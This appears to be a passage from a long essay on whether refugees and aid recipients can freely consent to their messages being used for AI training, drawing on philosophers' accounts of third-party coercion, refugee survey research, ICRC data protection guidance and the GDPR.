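If Bystander knows about the threat, he can keep Goodguy safe by taking his money, then return it when the danger has passed. This is almost no burden to Bystander, so on Enoch's account he owes Goodguy this help. The relevant comparison is now between Bystander keeping the money and holding it temporarily, and Goodguy never agreed to let him keep it.

Knowledge doesn't affect the guard in the same way, because Goodguy has no right to free protection. Profit doesn't either, since every guard makes a living from threats. But a guard who works with Badguy loses his fee, because Goodguy's right to be left alone also applies to anyone who helps violate it. A guard might do nothing to get rid of Badguy because the threats are good for business. Enoch treats such cases as a matter of degree.

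A company that asks for data can also become partly responsible for people's need in these ways. If it sold software to the army that shelled Mariam's town, it could hardly treat the shelling as unrelated to it. A telephone company that bought the exclusive right to carry prisoners' calls would have helped remove their alternatives, so it couldn't blame their lack of choice on bad luck.

Another of Dougherty's cases shows what a company should do when it knows that someone agreed to a consent screen because of a third party's threat. Bully will smash Victim's glasses unless she asks a stranger to pinch her. The stranger knows that asking is enough to save the glasses, so he would wrong her by pinching her. The teapot case was different because only breaking the teapot would save the vase. If an agency cuts off the food of anyone who presses no, pressing yes is enough to keep the ration, even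 if nobody trains a model on the messages. A vendor that knows about the rule can therefore leave Mariam's messages out of its training data without affecting her ration.

### Is the consent void, or is the recipient at fault?

Millum argues that an illegitimate threat always voids consent if it is strong enough to control the decision. Whoever receives the consent, the coercer has in effect made a choice that belonged to the victim. But the recipient may sometimes go ahead even though the consent is void. Suppose a coercer will beat a woman unless a certain tattooist tattoos her. The tattooist can't prevent the beating any other way, and she asks him for the tattoo. He may give it to her because this is a "reasonable joint decision", meaning one they would reach if each took the other's point of view as seriously as their own. He doesn't have to ruin himself for her sake. Similarly, someone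 who needs a bike to get to work and can't afford to give away $100 may buy a coerced seller's bike for $100, even though the seller would rather be given the money.

Millum applies this to medical research. In a genetic study of high blood pressure in Nigeria, 47% of the married women from one town reported asking their husbands' permission before they enrolled. A woman might ask because she and her husband make decisions together, or because he has threatened her, so the researchers have a duty to find out more. If a husband is forcing his wife to take part, they should look for a way to help her avoid it. They might say that she didn't meet the study's criteria, or give her a plaster to wear as if they had taken her blood. An agency worried about pressure within families could similarly show the same screen whether a person agrees or refuses.

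Kiener (2022), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, questions why the victim's consent should be called void when a reasonable joint decision does everything that valid consent does. Such a decision requires her request, releases the tattooist from his duty not to touch her, and means that he doesn't wrong her. Kiener proposes instead that consent is invalid if the recipient obtained it by coercion, and valid if coercion merely motivated it. A recipient obtains consent by coercion if he makes the threat or joins in it, exploits it to get something extra, or denies the victim an escape that he could reasonably provide. For example, a tattooist who charges a desperate customer five times the usual price has valid consent to the tattoo but not to the price.

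On this account, a recipient of consent can be at fault without knowing about the threat. In one example, a surgeon fails to notice that an uncle is forcing his niece to donate a kidney. The surgeon should have noticed, and hospital policy would have let him confidentially declare her incompatible. Kiener concludes that her consent to the operation is invalid.

Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, also looks at the recipient, arguing that consent is valid if the victim's options include everything the recipient has a duty to offer and no autonomy-reducing option that the recipient has a duty not to offer. This is close to Enoch's view, but without the comparisons. In practice, a company can ask whether it has offered the person everything it owes her.

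Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, find an awkward result of Gerver's test that also applies to data. Suppose a vendor knows that Mariam must press yes to keep her food, and promises her that it won't train on her messages. The vendor has then offered her everything it should, so her consent to training seems valid by Gerver's test. But it is valid only as long as the vendor doesn't train, so the vendor could never use it. Gerver denies that consent is valid in such cases, but Bajaj and Tomlin can't see how that follows from the test.

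Kiener uses a case that resembles the sale of data to raise a different problem. A man receives an envelope containing the login details for a stranger's bank account and a video of her writing them down at gunpoint. She has already escaped, and he can't contact her. He obviously mustn't log in, even though he has threatened nobody and can't offer her anything. Kiener explains that logging in would complete what the coercer started, when the man could spare her the loss by doing nothing.

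This explanation has a drawback. The man does nothing wrong until he logs in, so the victim's consent is valid, or has no settled status, until he relies on it. Kiener accepts this and compares it to King Midas's food, which becomes inedible at the same moment it turns to gold, even though turning to gold makes it inedible. Enoch thinks Kiener gets the cases right but leaves out the deeper explanation.

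Bajaj and Tomlin argue that the validity of consent comes in degrees, and that consent given under a severe threat from a third party is at most partially valid. Such consent weakens the recipient's duty not to act but doesn't remove it, so he may go ahead only if he also has a compelling independent reason, such as saving the victim's life. They argue mainly from cases in which someone will kill a woman unless she has sex with another man, who can't prevent the killing. Even if he may go ahead with her agreement, they say, he still wrongs her, and it would be insulting to call the sex fully consensual. They object that theories treating her consent as fully valid can't explain that wrong.

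### The agency, its vendor and a later buyer

None of these philosophers discusses AI training, but their accounts extend to it fairly easily. In the harsh version of Mariam's story, the agency tells her to release her messages for training or leave the food list. She has a right to the food and presses yes only to keep it. The agency pays a vendor to run the assistant, and the vendor knows about this condition and wants to train on the messages. Two years later, a lab that has never dealt with the camp buys the archive under a clause in the form that allowed such sales.

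| Account | Agency that set the condition | Vendor that knows about it | Lab that had no way of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enoch | No permission | No permission, because it could leave her messages out | Permission at first, but it should give the data up once it learns |
| Gerver | No permission | No permission if it owed her the assistant without training | Unclear, because it never offered her anything |
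| Kiener | No permission | No permission, because it denied her a cheap escape | Permission, because it didn't obtain her consent by coercion |
| Millum | Consent void, may not train | Consent void, may not train because she would prefer that it didn't | Consent void, but the lab is blameless until it learns |
| Bajaj and Tomlin | Consent invalid, may not train | Consent partially valid at most, and a better product is too weak a reason to train | The same as for the vendor, though the lab may be blameless |

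The accounts differ little on the vendor, which can't excuse itself by saying that the agency made the rule. It may still read Mariam's questions to answer them, since she wants it to. Training on them is different because it does nothing to protect her ration.

The answer could change if the agency checked the vendor's logs and struck off anyone whose messages the vendor had skipped. Mariam might then ask the vendor to go ahead, as Victim asked for the teapot to be smashed. Even so, the vendor should try to get the rule dropped. In one of Kiener's cases, the tattooist could end the threat with a phone call because the coercer is a great fan of his work. If he refuses, the victim's consent to the tattoo is invalid. A contractor the agency relies on may have similar influence.

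They disagree about the lab mainly because they disagree about innocent ignorance, which would be rare in practice. Anyone offered an archive of messages from people queuing for food has reason to ask how the seller got them, and a lab that doesn't ask is much like the careless surgeon. Once the lab knows, it resembles the man with the envelope, and only Gerver's test leaves any doubt that it must not use the messages. The lab should therefore ask before it buys, while it can still decline.

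The lab may also not have Mariam's consent at all. If I let one friend drive my car, that doesn't give another friend permission to take it. Likewise, a form that named only the agency and the vendor would not give a later buyer her consent, even if she had signed it freely.

### If injustice voids consent, does any survive?

If the agency guarantees everyone's food, and Mariam believes the guarantee and understands what she is agreeing to, the vendor and any buyer named in the form can rely on her consent. Some people will find this too lenient. They will object that Mariam wouldn't be answering an aid agency's questions at all if others had treated her justly, so no one should benefit from an agreement that resulted from the injustice.

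Enoch worries that if coercion depends on what people are entitled to, any agreement that results partly from less than perfectly just conditions could count as coerced, and almost no consent in the real world would be valid. Mariam couldn't validly consent to a doctor vaccinating her son, or to selling a spare blanket to a neighbour. Even if the doctor and the neighbour were blameless, they would still lack her permission.

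Millum and Kiener largely avoid the problem by counting only serious, illegitimate threats. The shelling that emptied Mariam's town did her terrible harm, but it wasn't a threat meant to make her sign a form. Enoch's comparisons also cover injustices that involve no threat. A sweatshop worker may validly consent to the job over unemployment, but has never consented to it over life in a fairer world economy. Whether a foreign shopper can rely on that consent depends partly on whether the worker has a right against the shopper to a better system, and on how far the shopper cooperates with the existing one.

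This keeps ordinary consent valid, but it makes a company's permission depend on what the company owes poor people abroad, which people deeply disagree about. Extreme cases are easier to judge. A lab that had lobbied for cuts to food aid and then recruited hungry people as raters would have a much weaker claim to their consent than a lab that had played no part in their hunger, though the second lab could still be exploiting them if it paid them badly.

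### Does calling consent void insult the person who gave it?

People also complain that philosophers are too quick to declare consent invalid. In the harsh version of the story, Mariam weighed her privacy against her children's food and chose well. Saying that her consent didn't count seems to treat her like a child. It also seems to leave her worse off, because a person who already has terrible options would lose the power to give permission too. And it appears to make her choose between saying that somebody wronged her and saying that she made her own decision.

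On Enoch's account, we don't have to make this choice. Goodguy may be proud of paying Badguy if that was safest for himself and others, and people can be proud only of what they themselves have done. He fully and autonomously consented to pay rather than be beaten, but he never consented to give up what Badguy owed him. Similarly, we can say that Mariam knew her own mind when she chose food over privacy, and that the agency still has no permission to train on her messages.

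The complaint is harder for Bajaj and Tomlin to answer. Suppose the agency will stop Mariam's food unless the vendor actually trains on her messages. The vendor has tried everything to change the rule, and Mariam asks it to go ahead. She may want her consent to ensure that the vendor does not wrong her. On Bajaj and Tomlin's account it can't, because her consent is only partially valid and some of the vendor's duty remains.

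They reply that on their account Mariam has a different option. She can let the vendor go ahead and still hold that it wronged her, which is impossible if valid consent removes the whole duty. They also doubt that the purpose of consent is to give people as much control as possible over who wrongs them. The second reply is better. The first would be more convincing if Mariam could choose between the two options, but on their account the vendor still wrongs her even if she would rather clear it.

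Appealing to Mariam's autonomy does little to justify a company's use of data obtained through coercion. If the company wants to respect her decisions, it can set the messages aside until the agency has dropped its rule, and then ask her again.

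## How free are refugees and aid recipients to refuse research?

In a survey of Syrian refugee families in Lebanon, 97% took part, although the fieldworkers told them that refusing carried no penalty. Habib (2019), a public health researcher at the American University of Beirut who led the survey, argues in *Ethical, methodological, and contextual challenges in research in conflict settings* that pressure probably helped produce that figure. Nobody asked the families for AI training data, but they were in much the same position as Mariam, because they relied on aid and the people asking had ties to aid organisations.

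Lebanon's labour ministry and three UN organisations asked a university to study child labour in the Bekaa Valley, where many refugees live in tents near farms. *Displacement, deprivation and hard work among Syrian refugee children in Lebanon* (Habib, Ziadee and colleagues, 2019) reports on the survey, which covered 1,902 households with 4,377 working children in 153 randomly chosen settlements. About three quarters of the households were severely short of food. Fieldworkers asked the woman who ran each household for oral consent, and also asked working children over eight whether they agreed. They promised confidentiality, paid nothing, and said that refusing wouldn't harm the family's relationship with any humanitarian, academic or government institution involved.

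### Who brought the researchers to the tent

Fieldworkers also told each family that the study was a joint effort of the university, UN organisations and a local NGO. They had to disclose this, because people can't give informed consent without knowing who wants the information. But families also learned that the fieldworkers had links to organisations that hand out aid. A mother who mostly believed the promise about refusing might still agree to take part rather than test it.

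The team found the right tents through the shaweesh, a labour broker who is also a Syrian refugee. A shaweesh rents tents to families, hires their children to work on farms and in workshops, and often mediates between families and aid organisations. A family that turned away visitors sent by the shaweesh would be refusing its landlord and its children's employer. The brokers may not have felt free to refuse either, because many of them operated on municipal land and the field team told them that the municipality had approved the research.

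The researchers hadn't planned to use brokers. In the pilot they approached tents directly, and families with working children often said they had none. Habib suggests that some feared deportation or losing aid, and that others were ashamed. A denial was also an easy way to refuse without saying no directly. The shaweesh knew which tents housed working children, so going through the shaweesh solved the sampling problem and took away that way of refusing.

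In Arsal and Qa'a, near the Syrian border, the army monitored the camps, and the team worked there with its permission. One resident said that soldiers had beaten a relative they suspected of helping militants. Habib doubts that people there felt free to withdraw. The university's ethics board had spent 20 months on the study, partly because it worried about consent and retaliation by employers, but its review did not remove the pressures on residents.

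### Is 97% suspiciously high?

Habib's description of the camps is better evidence of pressure than the rate itself, because refugees often agree to household surveys at similar rates. *Health status and health needs of older refugees from Syria in Lebanon*, for example, reports response rates of about 95%. According to *Challenges in Estimating Vaccine Coverage in Refugee and Displaced Populations*, only 1.4% of 1,634 households declined to be interviewed in Jordan, and 2.7% of 2,165 in Lebanon. In the Lebanese survey, 686 of the households interviewed were local families, not refugees. Even if all 58 refusals came from local families, more than nine in ten of the local families who answered the request would still have agreed. So people who depend much less on refugee aid also tend to agree to household surveys.

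A university team in Turkey came closer to testing how refugees respond to researchers independent of aid. Karadag, Kilic and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and lessons learned in mental health research among refugees*, describe a 2016 survey of Syrians in Ankara that the university funded and ran without an aid agency. Members of 229 households took part and 15 households, about 6%, refused. That is low, though roughly double the 3% who didn't take part in Lebanon. The comparison is rough because the team used snowball sampling, in which participants lead researchers to people they know, and this tends to reach willing people. The interviewers also carried approval papers, including one from the government's migration authority, so a nervous family may not have seen them as independent of the state.

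Refusal is much more common in some European studies. In *Mental Health and Resilience in Eritrean and Somali Refugees in Switzerland*, only 102 of the 390 people contacted took part. The others never came to the assessment, and the reasons they gave included work, childcare, lack of interest and mistrust. *Interventions to Increase the Reachability of Migrants in Germany* reports that in one phase of a health survey, 314 of 945 contacts ended in refusal. Syrians accounted for more than half of the refusals, and the most common reason people gave was lack of interest.

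Syrians may refuse freely once they no longer need anything from the person asking, but the researchers also asked in different ways, and it is much easier to miss an appointment across town than to send away someone standing outside your tent. Refusals can also be hard to tell apart from absences. In *Prevalence of common mental disorders among Syrian refugee children and adolescents*, a survey in Istanbul, 7% of the eligible children refused and another 15% were "unavailable", and some of those families may have been refusing politely.

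People also have ordinary reasons to agree to take part in research. In some places, it is rude to turn a visitor away. For *Developing guidelines for culturally relevant informed consent*, Chaar, Oliver and colleagues (2025) spoke to 11 Lebanese, Syrian and Palestinian community advisers in Lebanon. The advisers said they joined studies to learn, meet people, express themselves and help others.

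To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary who asks and keep everything else the same, which none of these surveys did. Suppose 97 of 100 families agreed to a request from agency staff, while 80 of 100 similar families agreed to the same request from independent staff. Then about 17 of the agency's 97 agreements, or one in six, would depend on who was asking. Even this result wouldn't be conclusive, because some families might refuse the independent staff only for being unfamiliar.

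A frightened person can also agree to a survey and then withhold information. In Habib's survey, one Syrian team member, who came from the same region as many of the refugees, received most of the reports of children who had died at work. Other families may have kept quiet about such deaths in front of Lebanese interviewers. Mariam can't protect herself this way. By the time the agency asks to train on her messages, she has already written them to get help.

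### When research looks like aid

Some people agree to take part because they don't know that they are being asked to join research, or that they can refuse. Nyirenda, Sariola and colleagues (2020), in *Structural coercion in the context of community engagement in global health research*, studied three medical research projects in Malawi through observation, 43 interviews and 17 focus groups. In the rural project, researchers worked with government health workers who handed out bed nets, and some villagers thought the project was a government programme. Such programmes are usually compulsory. "When researchers approach us, one cannot refuse," one villager said. When focus groups were asked to name the research projects in their villages, people listed aid charities such as World Vision. The Chichewa word *mabungwe* covers both research and aid organisations.

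The researchers had held public meetings and involved local leaders partly in order to inform people and give them a say. But leaders thanked them for bringing "development" to the village, which made the misunderstanding worse. (Whether leaders can agree on other people's behalf is a separate question.)

In *Recruitment of Refugees for Health Research*, refugees similarly indicated that people are more likely to join a study if they think it is mandatory, and that new arrivals may well think so. The paper therefore advises researchers not to recruit people soon after they reach a host country. Mariam's agency asked her within weeks of registration, when she had good reason to treat its messages as instructions.

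Researchers often use the term "therapeutic misconception" for several different beliefs. A man may think he must join a study to keep his rations, which is false if the researchers are telling the truth when they say he can refuse. He may also mistake the study itself for a form of aid. Or he may think he will see a better doctor if he joins, and in the Malawian hospital project he could well have been right. A clear explanation can correct the first two beliefs if they are false, but it would only confirm the third if it is true.

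The confusion can also hurt aid organisations. In 1996 the drug company Pfizer tested an antibiotic on patients during a meningitis epidemic in Nigeria and withheld key information from them. According to *Scoping review and thematic analysis of informed consent in humanitarian emergencies* (Thomson, Mehta and Robinson, 2024), the resulting anger contributed significantly to a boycott of polio vaccination in three northern states in 2003. If refugees can't tell an agency's AI project from its food distribution, a scandal about the AI project could keep them from collecting food.

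### The empty choice

Jill Fisher, who studies clinical trials in the United States, introduced the term structural coercion in 2013 for cases in which social, economic and political conditions compel people to enrol in research. She gives the example of poor Americans without health insurance who join trials to get treatment or income. They join to reduce the danger they already face from illness and poverty, not because a researcher threatens them. They may understand the trial perfectly and still see it as their best option.

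Kingori (2015) develops this idea in *The 'empty choice'*, using fieldwork in East and West Africa between 2007 and 2014. The fieldwork included 42 interviews and 11 focus groups with the nurses, doctors and fieldworkers who recruit participants. Kingori had an illustrator draw a scene that the staff knew well. A mother with a small child is about to join a long queue at a government clinic, where one exhausted nurse is vaccinating babies and the vaccine may run out. A research clinic on the same grounds has chairs, modern equipment and no queue. The mother can decline to enrol her child in the study, but Kingori argues that this is an "empty choice" for someone who puts her child's health first.

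One nurse said no one had made the women in her studies join, but asked, "what choice do they really have?" A doctor called the consent process a farce. She had to make sure she wasn't coercing a mother who had already lost children for lack of a bed net or antibiotics, and she said she didn't need to do anything to coerce her.

These are the staff's views, and the mothers might have described their decisions differently. Staff also have an interest in blaming the system. Kingori had suggested that the drawing show a fieldworker asking the mother to enrol. The staff objected that this made them look coercive, and the illustrator changed the drawing. The staff may have been right about where most of the pressure came from, but fieldworkers did approach mothers in the queue.

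Structural coercion isn't coercion on Wertheimer's account, because no one threatens to take away something the mother is owed. It is closer to what Olsaretti calls a non-voluntary choice. Kingori's comparison to "your money or your life" goes too far, because a robber creates the danger, while a research clinic offers a way out of it. Steel and Wendler would say that a desperate patient can still choose voluntarily. The mother's consent may well be valid, and if the research clinic closed, her only option would be to wait in the queue.

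The idea does show that a better consent form can't solve Mariam's problem. Kingori concludes that foreign institutions that want free consent should do much more to strengthen local health systems. For Mariam's agency, the equivalent is to keep a staffed help desk open, so that people who dislike the assistant's terms can get help there instead.

People who join a study freely may still not be free to leave. Researchers use the term "soft coercion" for the position of trial participants with HIV who need drugs for life and can get them only through the trial. Refugees could be just as stuck with an optional assistant once the agency has closed its help desk.

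### Little guidance and less evidence

Thomson and colleagues searched five databases for work on consent to research in humanitarian emergencies and found 30 relevant publications. Fourteen discuss people's vulnerability to coercion, and as many discuss language and local culture. Twelve discuss security and privacy, ten discuss distrust of researchers, and eight say that people may see researchers as authorities they have to obey. Seven describe the belief that people must join research to get aid.

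These numbers show how often writers mention a problem, not how often it occurs in camps. Seventeen of the 30 publications are themselves literature reviews. Thomson and colleagues count only two with an intervention, one a survey of people who had worked on an Ebola outbreak response and the other interviews with ethics board members. The review is therefore a useful catalogue of worries, but it doesn't measure how many refugees agree out of fear.

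One case in it closely resembles Mariam's. Researchers wanted to compare a commercial tuberculosis test with standard methods, using patients' sputum samples. The risk to patients was low, and the researchers hadn't intended to ask for their consent. The ethics board of Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical aid organisation, insisted that they ask, and that they tell patients the study was for commercial benefit. By that standard, Mariam's agency should tell her plainly that a company will profit from her messages. This would give her a reason to refuse, though it wouldn't make refusing easier.

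Official research guidelines contain little about refugees. *Ethical Considerations in Research With People From Refugee and Asylum Seeker Backgrounds* (Davidson, Hammarberg and Fisher, 2023) reviews 14 national and international ethics guidelines, found by screening 2,187 documents. All 14 mention vulnerability, four define it, and only one explicitly addresses the vulnerability of refugees and asylum seekers. There are a few useful remarks elsewhere. Australia's national statement, for example, lists the relationship between government authorities and refugees as one that may make consent less voluntary. The national guidelines in the review all come from countries that resettle refugees through the UN, so the review doesn't show what researchers must do in Lebanon or Bangladesh.

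### Does paying people make it worse?

Researchers disagree about whether it is acceptable to pay people in such need. *Ethical standards for mental health and psychosocial support research in emergencies* (Chiumento, Rahman and colleagues, 2017) describes the dispute in a review of 59 sources. O'Mathuna suggests that incentives are more likely to be coercive in an emergency, and that it can be wrong to pay people for more than their time and expenses. Benatar replies that incentives can't be coercive. In many poor countries, research may give people health care that they have a right to but can't otherwise get. Benatar doesn't consider this coercive as long as the benefits of taking part outweigh the risks.

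Benatar is right about cash under Wertheimer's definition, because nobody is entitled to a researcher's money and so offering it is not a threat. O'Mathuna's worry makes more sense as one about undue inducement. But Benatar's argument is weaker for health care, because people have a right to it. If their government owes them the care, a foreign researcher who offers it is only making an offer. But if the researcher's own organisation owes them the care, making it conditional on research is a threat, as it would be with Mariam's rations.

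Recipients and researchers sometimes disagree about paying research participants. One of Chaar and colleagues' community advisers said that money wasn't important, while another said that people would be less motivated without it, given the state of the economy. Researchers from War Child, the aid organisation behind the project, were more worried about payment. One said that people would "just agree, because they are desperate to receive anything". Several preferred to cover the costs that stop people from taking part, such as transport, phone data or childcare. But one of Kingori's interviewees, who ran studies, wanted to pay African participants a proper salary based on local wages, and asked why Africans should work for research for free.

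Habib's team paid participants nothing and still had 97% participation. Any pressure to take part came from something other than payment, so an agency can't show that consent is free by pointing out that it didn't pay people. Withholding payment may just leave people who are under pressure uncompensated as well.

### What might make refusal easier

Researchers have proposed many remedies and tried several, but there is very little evidence about which of them make people freer to refuse.

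An obvious step is to have someone other than the aid provider ask for consent. The Ankara team did this, and some of its interviewers were refugees, but there was no comparison group. In Ethiopia, many participants withdrew from a child health study when ethnic violence and a change of government made people suspicious of outsiders. Thomson and colleagues report that the team responded by stressing that it worked for a university, not the government. It also met village leaders, joined in prayers and set up community advisory boards, so it is unclear how much its independence helped. Still, the withdrawals show that poor people under strain sometimes leave a study in large numbers.

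Separation also works only if people believe it is real. A War Child researcher told Chaar and colleagues that people who decline may expect it to count against them elsewhere, because they assume "the organizations talk among each other". That assumption is reasonable in a camp where agencies share registration lists.

Seven publications in Thomson and colleagues' review recommend asking for consent again as circumstances change. This would help people who agreed at a difficult time. But some of the advisers in Lebanon thought that consent, once given, was binding, like a job contract. "As long as there is a signature, I'm bound by it," one said. Someone who believes this will hear the second request as a reminder of an obligation, so researchers need to explain from the start that people can withdraw their consent.

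Chokshi, Thera and colleagues (2007), in *Valid Consent for Genomic Epidemiology in Developing Countries*, suggest a version for emergencies, based on malaria research in Africa. When a parent brings in a very sick child, clinicians would ask only for permission to take blood. Researchers would ask later, when the parent was under less stress, whether they could use it for research. However, families may be hard to find once they have gone home. An agency with a chat assistant would have much less trouble reaching people later. It could answer Mariam's question about the cough today and ask in three months whether it could use her messages for training, provided it kept them out of any training run until then.

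Researchers can also check people's understanding, typically by asking them to explain the study in their own words, including their right to refuse. Chaar and colleagues recommend this in a guideline they haven't yet tested. It should identify people who think a study is compulsory, but it is less likely to help those who know they may refuse and feel pressured anyway. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms*, which concerned a genetic study, participants clearly knew that taking part was voluntary, yet many felt some pressure. Some of that pressure was harmless, since half felt a social duty to take part and nearly all trusted the researchers. It would be more revealing to ask a refugee what she thinks would happen to her food if she refused. Even then, she may repeat what the leaflet says without believing it.

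The most promising remedy is to treat people who refuse exactly as well as people who agree, because this changes what people lose by refusing, not just what they know about it. Chokshi and colleagues say researchers should ensure similar health care for patients who don't take part, and their sample form promises a child "the best possible treatment either way". They don't report whether this changed how many parents refused. Equal care is also expensive where the research clinic is far better than the public one, because the researchers would have to treat everyone who came.

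Mariam's agency could easily let people refuse without losing food or help, because it already has to feed everyone and the assistant can answer her questions just as well without training on them. It would be harder to convince people who remember what happened in Bangladesh that refusing is safe. Habib's fieldworkers gave families their word, and that may not have been enough. The agency could also let an outside auditor compare how quickly people who pressed no and people who pressed yes got their rations and had their complaints answered. It could then publish the results in the camp before asking anyone else for consent.

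## Why do humanitarian data rules avoid relying on consent?

If an agency can't convince people that refusing is safe, it could stop asking for their consent and find another justification for using their data. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends this for much humanitarian work in its data protection handbook, a standard reference for aid organisations (current edition 2024).

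The handbook is advisory, but its structure comes from data protection law. An organisation needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data, and consent is one of six. The others are the vital interest of the person or someone else, the public interest, the organisation's legitimate interest, a contract with the person, and a legal obligation.

### A question with only one usable answer

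The ICRC gives the example of an organisation that interviews families in an emergency to plan food, health and protection programmes. The organisation should tell the families what it will do with their answers, but basing the interviews on consent "would not be meaningful", because people in such need have no real choice but to accept whatever use of their data comes with the aid. In general, an organisation can't use consent as its legal basis if it couldn't help someone who withheld consent.

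Asking for Mariam's consent is pointless. This objection differs slightly from the claim that such consent is coerced, since her agency may fairly insist on knowing how many people she feeds. If she says no, the agency can't work out what to give her. If she says yes and later changes her mind, it would have to stop using a record it still needs. A consent form suggests that she has a choice, so it would be more honest to tell her what the agency needs and why.

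The ICRC also advises against relying on consent when the person is missing or unconscious, when fighting keeps staff away, or when an organisation has to list a whole displaced population for an aid distribution. It gives the same advice for new technology that passes data between many companies in several countries. Few people could judge the risks, so the ICRC thinks an organisation shouldn't use their consent to make them responsible for those risks. A chat assistant that runs on an outside company's model fits this description well.

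Some organisations have taken people's fingerprints to record their consent. The ICRC calls this highly problematic, since it can mean collecting biometric data just to document an agreement about other data.

### Who has to justify the use

Vital interest covers data that an organisation needs to protect someone's life, health, dignity or security. After a flood, an agency can register survivors for food and water on this basis without asking each of them for consent. It may use this basis only to provide that kind of help.

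Public interest applies to work that national or international law assigns to the organisation, such as UNHCR's work with refugees. It suits a food distribution where nobody can tell whether each person's life is at stake. Legitimate interest is broader and covers activities within an organisation's mission, including preventing fraud and working more efficiently, as long as people's rights don't outweigh the organisation's interest.

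Both of these bases require the data to be truly necessary, not just convenient. The ICRC applies the same standard to contracts. In its example, an organisation hands its staff files to an outside firm. The organisation needs them to employ people, but it chose to outsource the files, so it can't claim that its staff contracts require the transfer.

In practice, this moves responsibility from the person to the organisation. An agency that relies on Mariam's consent can answer a complaint by producing her signature, but one that relies on vital interest has to show that it needed the data and used it only for that purpose. The ICRC also expects a data protection impact assessment, a written study of what could go wrong and how to prevent it. If the risks are very high, the organisation should consider not collecting the data.

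Mariam keeps some protections whatever basis the agency relies on to use her data. The agency must still tell her what it is doing, for example through posters, leaflets or a group talk at a distribution. It should also offer her the right to object, preferably when it collects the data. However, the ICRC expects her to give an adequate justification for objecting, and the agency may continue using the data if it needs it on another basis.

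### What European law adds

Recitals in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also caution against relying on consent from people who can't easily refuse. Under Recital 42, consent isn't free if someone has no genuine choice or can't refuse or withdraw without detriment. Recital 43 adds that consent shouldn't serve as a legal basis where there is a "clear imbalance" between the person and the organisation, particularly if the organisation is a public authority. Recitals guide courts in interpreting the regulation but don't create duties by themselves.

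Article 7(4) of the GDPR, which is binding, requires anyone judging whether consent is free to take "utmost account" of whether an organisation made a service conditional on consent to data use that the service doesn't need. Suppose the agency lets people use its assistant only if they agree to model training. The assistant can answer a question about rice without being trained on that question, so this consent would very probably not count as freely given.

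European law is stricter here than Wertheimer's account of coercion, which allows an agency to attach conditions to help it doesn't owe. Article 7(4) applies even to a service that nobody owes Mariam, because it concerns whether getting the service depends on consenting to the data use. Regulators can therefore judge a consent form without first settling what refugees have a right to.

The GDPR also gives people a somewhat stronger right to object than the ICRC does. When someone objects on grounds relating to her own situation, the organisation must stop using her data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. But the GDPR right covers only data use based on public interest or legitimate interest, while the ICRC's also covers vital interest.

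These protections may not cover Mariam. International organisations such as UNHCR have legal immunities and follow their own data policies. An American vendor with no European office could also train on a refugee camp's messages without the GDPR applying. But if the vendor's European office does the training, the GDPR protects her wherever she lives.

### One record, three uses

In its chapter on AI, the ICRC advises organisations to find separate legal bases for training a system, using it, and later improving it with new data. The last is easy to miss because some products keep training on what people enter, so an agency that buys one may be supplying training data every time a refugee asks a question. People who agreed to share their details for aid may not expect this.

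An organisation that wants to reuse old data must first ask whether the new purpose is compatible with the one it collected the data for. The ICRC lists five things to consider:

- how closely the two purposes are linked
- the relationship between the person and the organisation, and what she would expect
- how sensitive the data is
- what could happen to her as a result
- what safeguards are in place

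The organisation can rely on its original legal basis if the new use is compatible, but otherwise needs a new one. A use that could threaten someone's life, safety, dignity or freedom is never compatible.

Mariam's registration record holds her name, phone number, fingerprints and family size. The ICRC doesn't discuss a case like hers, but its tests can be applied to three uses of the record: delivering her food, forecasting how much food the camp will need next season, and training the vendor's general model.

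| Legal basis | Delivering food | Forecasting needs | Training the vendor's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital interest | Yes, for data the distribution needs | Only if the forecast serves an emergency | No |
| Public interest | Yes, if food aid is in the agency's mandate | Yes, if planning is in its mandate | No, because the vendor doesn't share the mandate |
| Legitimate interest | Yes, for example to prevent fraud | Yes, with names and fingerprints removed | Weak for the agency, and the vendor would need its own |
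| Consent | Not meaningful | Not needed if the use is compatible | Possible only if refusing is safe and she understands the use |

Under the necessity test, even an agency distributing food may collect only the data it needs to do so. It plainly needs to know family size. It needs fingerprints only if it can't prevent double claims in a less intrusive way, which is roughly what UNHCR and the Rohingya refugees disagree about.

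Forecasting does well on the compatibility test. The ICRC gives the example of an organisation that uses old distribution records to study how people move, so that it can place supplies before the next emergency. Mariam would probably expect an agency to plan ahead, and a forecast needs only the number of people in each part of the camp. The answer would change if the agency used the same records to predict which families were lying about their size. The purpose would still be humanitarian, but a wrong prediction could leave a family without food.

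The vendor's model meets almost none of the criteria. It has little to do with food aid, Mariam has never dealt with the company, and the agency can't reverse the training or control what the company does next. The ICRC says explicitly that public interest belongs to the organisation with the mandate and can't be transferred. It also warns that some companies may approach aid organisations mainly to get access to their data.

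Training the agency's own assistant falls in between. The agency has a legitimate interest in giving better answers, and it could reasonably argue that learning from questions about opening hours is compatible with the original purpose of answering them. That argument is much harder to make for a message about a sick child. Under the GDPR, legitimate interest wouldn't be enough for such a message, because using health data also requires one of a short list of special justifications, such as explicit consent.

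The other legal bases therefore cover the data use that aid requires, but they generally don't cover using the data for someone else's product. For that, the agency can either rely on consent, which the ICRC distrusts, or not share the data.

The ICRC does think consent can sometimes work for AI. In its main example, a phone company or social network messages its customers to ask whether it may analyse their data for a humanitarian organisation. The ICRC recommends telling them the results of the impact assessment, perhaps showing them a simulation of how the data use might affect them, and giving them an easy way to withdraw. These customers can usually say no without risking a meal. An agency that wanted to use the same method with Mariam would first have to make sure she could too.

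### How Rohingya refugees' data reached Myanmar

The Rohingya in Bangladesh had reason to worry about where their data would go years before the dispute over iris scans and rations. In 2018 UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered refugees from Myanmar and gave them "Smart Cards", which they needed for food, health care and other services. Bangladesh also wanted the data so that Myanmar could check who was eligible to return. Between 2018 and 2021 Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names with biometric and other details, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021). UNHCR said it had no part in preparing the lists of names, but confirmed that those from 2019 onwards used data from the joint registration.

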